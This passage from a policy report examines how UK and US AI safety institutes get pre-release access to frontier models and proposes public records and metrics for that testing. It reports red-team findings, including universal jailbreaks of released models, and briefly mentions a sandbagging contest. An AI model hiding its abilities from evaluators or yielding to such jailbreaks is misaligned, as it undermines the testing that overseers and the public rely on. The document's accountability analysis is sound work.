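A coverage rate would capture little of this influence, because some of the best-documented effects of CAISI's work come from tests that would not count as pre-deployment. CAISI tested Fable 5's new classifier three weeks after the model's launch, and it attacked ChatGPT Agent after release. If OpenAI's approved partners already had GPT-5.6 when CAISI did its extra tests, those tests also came after the first release.

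### Releasing a model with known faults

Before Fable 5's launch, UK AISI "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks in a brief initial testing window, according to Anthropic. Anthropic released the model anyway and disclosed the finding the same day. Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI would have finished the jailbreak with another week.

A week later, a member of the Lords made a stronger claim in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief. The peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested the models but neither confirmed nor denied the findings. Anthropic's launch post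 mentions only the partial cyber jailbreak, so the claim about dangerous substances has weaker support.

Britain has no obvious way to act if UK AISI finds that a model poses a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. When an MP asked what the government could do in that case, Narayan replied that it regulates AI where people use it, and cited laws on public procurement and on chemical and biological incidents. A procurement law can keep a risky model out of government offices, but it doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

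Developers can reasonably argue that not every jailbreak should block a release. Anthropic believes that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". UK AISI's record supports the first claim. If every tested system has a universal jailbreak, a rule of "no known jailbreaks" would have blocked all of them, including the model that took 7 hours to break. This does not establish that any particular fault was acceptable, and the company making that judgement loses money by waiting.

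What's missing is an agreed way to decide which faults are serious enough to hold up a release. After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could discover or obtain it

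On such a scale, the Amazon technique would probably score low, since weaker models could do the same work. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score much higher on the first two points, because they worked on long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's ability intact. Forkast, a news site, pointed out that the government had disabled Fable 5 over similar problems, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly despite potentially more severe findings. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had mitigated the reported attacks before the general launch, but it is good evidence that the severity of an institute's findings did not decide which model the government restricted.

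### Grok, and harms that nobody was testing for

In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that UK AISI's analysis of models before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", referring to xAI's chatbot. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that a number of those cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

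This could have happened in several ways. UK AISI may not have had the relevant version of Grok before release, since no public record connects a pre-release test to a particular Grok model. It may have had the model but not tested for this problem. Or it may have found the problem and xAI may have ignored it, though nothing public suggests that. If UK AISI had access, the second explanation is the most likely, because its trends report describes work on hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society, mostly with language models. Testing what a model knows about viruses, for example, may not show what images it will make of real people.

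It would be unfair to judge an institute by a harm it was never asked to look for. Britain has other bodies and laws for illegal images, and the Online Safety Act covers many AI services once they are in use. The criticism applies more to how ministers use the institute's record. Lloyd spoke of "tangible changes" in reply to a question about testing models and building in safeguards such as suicide prevention, but the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic describe from that year concern biological misuse, jailbreaks and the security of AI agents. A reader who took the answer at face value would think UK AISI had been checking for something it may never have tested.

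### When nothing changes

A test can be worth doing even if the developer releases the model exactly as planned, since sometimes there is nothing to fix. Some of the benefit may also come before the test, because a developer that expects expert attackers may build better safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It did not link the increase to the institutes, and outsiders cannot know how much the prospect of their tests contributed.

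The clearer benefit is early warning. The minister in the Lords debate said that after UK AISI tested Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on what to do. The two bodies also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. A bank that repairs its old software is safer from a hacker using Mythos, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

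This kind of benefit also extends to models the institute will never see before release. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If so, the abilities of a closed model announced in April indicate what anyone might be able to download between August and November. UK AISI's trends report describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that an ability exists and attackers being able to use it. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen that period, and defenders can learn from an early test that it has begun.

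Warnings matter most for models with a restricted release. When a developer sells a model to everyone, British security experts can test it on the first day. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so most British companies and regulators could not test it. UK AISI's access gave the government its own source of information about it besides Anthropic.

It is difficult to establish how much the warnings achieved. According to the minister, many of the basic precautions against older attacks also work against the new models, so much of the advice would have been sound without any test. A test can add urgency and help show which attacks will get cheaper first. The government has not said in these answers how many companies acted on the advice, or how long before the public announcement it could issue it. If UK AISI had the model for only a few days, the warning may have reached regulators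 barely before the news coverage did.

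## What should an institute publish about its access?

British MPs asked for most of the missing facts in May 2024. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found and what the developers had changed as a result. It also asked whether any developer had declined to make a change, and which models the institute had failed to get access to and why. The committee thought the government should name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification.

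This list is good mainly because it covers failures as well as successes. A reader who knew which models the institute had missed could calculate a coverage rate.

### Three refusals by two governments

The government had already declined to name models. On 17 April 2024 an MP asked Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, whether the institute had received the next generation of models and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the specifics were "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). Politico published its story about the missing models two days later. After the committee's report, a journalist asked the department whether it had tested every model that companies had agreed to provide, but the department did not respond, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared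 to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

A general election followed, and the committee published the new government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its own report. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary, the government wrote that the institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a second summary, adds that work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after release. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. In November 2026 MPs still listed the institute's lack of any legal power to get models as a gap.

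The third refusal came in January 2026. An MP assumed that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The minister added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

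Ministers don't apply these reasons consistently, which makes them less convincing. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch. In July Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all giving the institute early access to recent models. So naming a model or a company isn't always too sensitive, at least when the disclosure is favourable.

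The public has since learned some of what the committee wanted, mostly from the institute's posts and the developers' system cards. But no British official appears to have named a change that a developer refused to make. This falls well short of the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in which the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and said the institute would make its work available to the world.

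### What the department measures instead

The institute's parent department, DSIT, already publishes a figure that people can check. Its July 2026 annual report has 12 key indicators, including the share of homes and businesses that can get gigabit broadband, which rose from 47% in September 2021 to 86% in July 2025. The department defines the figure, names the source, gives the dates of updates and notes which kinds of connection the measure excludes.

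The same report has none of this for AI testing, though it records that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and sets out a further £240 million for it in the department's research budget. The only indicator for trusted technology is still the share of adults who report online harm in a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The survey covers about 50 kinds of harm, and the share was 63% in 2022, 68% in mid-2024 and 66% in mid-2025. The number of frontier models UK AISI tests would have little effect on this figure, because most of its work is on other dangers.

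The department also lists ten principal risks to its work, none of which is about losing access to models. The institute lost access less than two months after the report came out.

DSIT says it is updating its indicators to fit its new priorities, so it could add one for the institute. The broadband figure would be a useful template because it is a coverage rate, with a numerator, a denominator and a list of exclusions.

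### Rules that the public can't read

In the US, even the rules for testing are secret. The executive order of June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

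Some of the companies it applies to have read it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that went through a draft in Washington on 4 August, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than 25 organisations from left and right then asked the White House to publish the text. Their argument, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, was that secrecy helps the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source ones were mostly left out of the preview. (Forlini's sources did mention some smaller companies at the meeting.)

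The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first responded with 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). At the end of October it declined to produce the key documents at all, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The fullest account of that refusal comes from a small news site, Bot Mutiny, whose *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long.

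Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot calculate a coverage rate for the models under the framework. The order does not publicly define a "covered frontier model", as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If officials announced that they had tested every covered model, outsiders would not know whether they had tested 20 models or two. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the planned framework would also exempt lower-cost open models. If the final version includes this exemption, some widely used models may never be counted.

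There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. If the exact threshold were public, a foreign government could learn what American testers can detect, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. But publishing the number of models covered, and how many days the government had with each, would create neither risk.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the framework under exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. Commercial secrecy doesn't seem to be the legal obstacle, since the government did not cite exemption 4, which covers trade secrets.

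### Forms that already exist

An institute that wanted to publish more could build on existing work, since several organisations already record or define parts of what testers get. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, produced the AEF-1 standard. The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index and surveys them about their practices.

| Template | Whose conduct it covers | What it covers about access |
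|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's survey | Developers | For o3, the versions that OpenAI supplied and the state of the safeguards |
| AEF-1 | Independent testers and the developers they test | Minimum time, such as 20 business days for substantially novel systems |
| European Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Time for testing, and when a developer can skip outside evaluators |
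| Charnock and colleagues' three levels | Developers and outside testers | Time, versions, tools and documents |
| METR's index and reports | METR | Durations for five of eight evaluations; versions and documents for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| System cards | Developers | Whatever the developer decides to disclose |

The three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose are the most detailed. But they are meant for deciding what access testers should get, and an institute would have to adapt them to report what it did get. The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, so it can penalise a developer for giving testers three days, but it isn't designed to show how well an institute used that time.

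None of these templates was written for a government institute that has to account for a year's work, and none has an obvious place to list a model that the institute requested but never received. Much of what the public currently knows about testing times comes from miclchen's blog post.

### One page per model

An institute could instead publish a one-page record for every frontier release, including those it missed. The table below lists ten entries for such a record. The last column gives the entries for UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, based on what OpenAI and Transformer have published.

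| Entry | What the institute would write | GPT-5.5 at UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Model family; dates of wide staff use, first outside use and general release | April 2026; date of staff use not disclosed |
| Outcome | Tested, not offered, blocked by a government, or not tested for lack of capacity | Tested |
| Time | Date of first access; date the released version arrived; usable days; token budget | Dates not disclosed |
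| Versions | Checkpoints, launch version and pre-mitigation version; which safeguards were off | A checkpoint representing the launch version and one with reduced refusals |
| Tools | Any access beyond black-box, named tool by tool | Not disclosed |
| Help | Monitors' outputs, safeguard rules, exemption from bans | Not disclosed |
| Subjects | Areas tested and areas skipped | Hacking ability and cyber safeguards; skipped areas not listed |
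| Findings | Serious faults and the effort needed to find them | Universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work |
| Response | Fixes made, declined and checked | OpenAI changed the safeguards; the institute couldn't check the final version |
| Terms | Whether the developer could read, cut, delay or block the report | Not disclosed |

GPT-5.5 is one of the best-documented cases, but these accounts still leave large gaps, including the dates of access, the tools, the help and the terms. These details would be some of the safest to publish. An attacker learns very little from knowing that testers had a model for nine working days, or that the developer could read their report in advance.

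The committee's 2024 list would not have filled all these gaps either. It included "the nature of the testing", which a minister could have described as "cyber and biology" without saying how long the tests took or which version the testers had. The record keeps the committee's questions about findings and refused changes, and adds the details needed to interpret the answers.

The institute should open a record for every qualifying release on the day it comes out, so that the records include the models it missed. It should also leave unknown entries visible and give the reason, such as "developer declined to disclose". Without these rules, an institute could publish full records of its best work and omit the rest.

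This wouldn't take much staff time. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year. At that pace, it would write 16 pages a year on tested models, mostly facts that testers need for their own work anyway. It would write only a few lines on each missed model.

### Twelve short tests or four long ones

Records like these would let people compare institutes, though not by a single number. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year. Institute A tests 12 of them for three days each, with the safeguards on and no fine-tuning. Institute B tests four for 25 days each, with access to pre-mitigation versions and fine-tuning.

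| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 12 | 4 |
| Coverage rate | 60% | 20% |
| Days per model | 3 | 25 |
| Model-days (models × days) | 36 | 100 |
| Usable model-days, if set-up takes 2 days per model | 12 | 92 |
| Pre-mitigation versions | None | All 4 |
| Fine-tuning | None | All 4 |

A has three times as many models as B, but B has nearly three times as many model-days. After subtracting set-up time, B has almost eight times as many days, because A spends two of its three days on each model setting up. The term "days" also needs a definition. If B's 25 days are calendar days, they contain 17 to 19 weekdays, slightly fewer than the European Code's 20.

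A ministry might want to combine these figures into one score. A simple way is to divide each institute's result by the better of the two results, and then choose a weight, w, for the number of models:

score = w × (models ÷ 12) + (1 − w) × (model-days ÷ 100)

A wins by 0.74 to 0.60 if the number of models gets 60% of the weight, but B wins by 0.73 to 0.62 if it gets 40%. They tie at about 49%, so a small, defensible change in the weight decides the winner.

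The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the ministry measures each institute against the most it could have done, which is 20 models and 500 model-days (25 days on each). A then gets 60% for models and 7.2% for days, while B gets 20% for both. With 40% of the weight on models, A now wins by 0.28 to 0.20, whereas B won before. Adding a third component for fine-tuning would help B again. Whoever designs the score can largely choose the result, so an institute that designs its own will be tempted to choose a score that favours it.

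A score like this also gives every model equal weight. Suppose one of the 20 releases is far more dangerous than the others, and nobody knows which. If both institutes choose models at random, A has a 60% chance of testing the dangerous one and B has a 20% chance. Even if B's long tests always detect the danger, A is more likely to catch it as long as its short tests detect it more than a third of the time.

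Critics also tend to judge an institute by what it fails to prevent, as Anneliese Dodds did over Grok in the debate that Westminster Brief transcribed.

The case for B is much stronger if it can tell in advance which models are likely to be dangerous. Suppose the four models it tests include the dangerous one 80% of the time. Then even if A's twelve always include it, A's short tests would have to work more than 80% of the time to do better. They might do that for a familiar danger that the model doesn't hide, but they would probably do worse on an ability that refusals conceal or that only fine-tuning brings out, like those in UK AISI's sandbagging contest.

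A mixture of the two plans looks better than either one. An institute could test 12 models for three days each, then keep testing the two most worrying ones until day 25. This would take 80 model-days, fewer than B uses, and is close to the tiered system that UK AISI described in 2024. But it depends on developers allowing three more weeks after an alarming first result, when they may be least willing to wait.

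The figures also can't show which institute is better run. B may have tested four models because it chose to, or because developers offered it only four. Unlike a score, the "outcome" entry in the record would show which of these happened.

### What should stay secret, and for how long

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this private, but for how long depends on the entry. The name and launch date of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors, and leaking them could do a company considerable harm. Most of that value is gone on launch day. After that, publishing the date an institute received the model seems unlikely to cause commercial harm. Anthropic itself published the three-working-day figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

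Security reasons can last longer. A jailbreak can stay dangerous after the developer has fixed it, because a similar attack may work on other models. The "subjects" entry also needs care, because a public note that nobody had tested a new model for biological misuse might reassure nobody and encourage people looking for a model to misuse.

Refusals are the most awkward entries to publish, because a company that expects to be named each time it says no might stop cooperating altogether. This is a serious worry, but secrecy doesn't protect companies very well now. The Financial Times reported within weeks that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. An official record might be better for a developer than a newspaper story, because it could also give the reason, such as a government's request.

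Delayed publication would deal with many of these problems. An institute could publish the dates, versions and tools on the day of release, and hold back the findings for 90 days or until the developer has fixed the faults. Some findings would appear after most users had moved to a newer model (Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 after 73 days), but they would still be useful for judging the institute.

Where an exact figure is too sensitive, a range can be enough. The institute could report access as under 5, 5 to 19, or 20 or more working days, and use similar ranges for faults. The ranges have to be fixed in advance and tied to a particular model and date, conditions that "over 30 models" doesn't meet.

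In American freedom of information cases, the government often has to produce a list, called a Vaughn index, that describes each document it is withholding and gives the legal reason. The public knows the title, date and length of the secret testing framework from such an index. An institute could list its unreleased models in the same way, for example as "model 17, tested in March, name withheld until release". Readers could then count the tests before they knew the models' names.

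Some information will have to stay classified, so an institute needs someone outside its own department to review it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does this for the spy agencies. Its members see secret material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. MPs might struggle with the technical details of an AI evaluation, so they would probably need an auditor with expert staff.

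The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified standards under the American framework. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. Outside checking would take some time and money, though the centres already work under contract for the Defense Department.

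The same centres could check an institute's access records, but they can more easily be independent of developers than of the government that funds them. A parliamentary committee or national auditor would be more convincing when the claim in doubt is a minister's. Either could report each year whether ministers' public figures match the institute's records, without naming any models.
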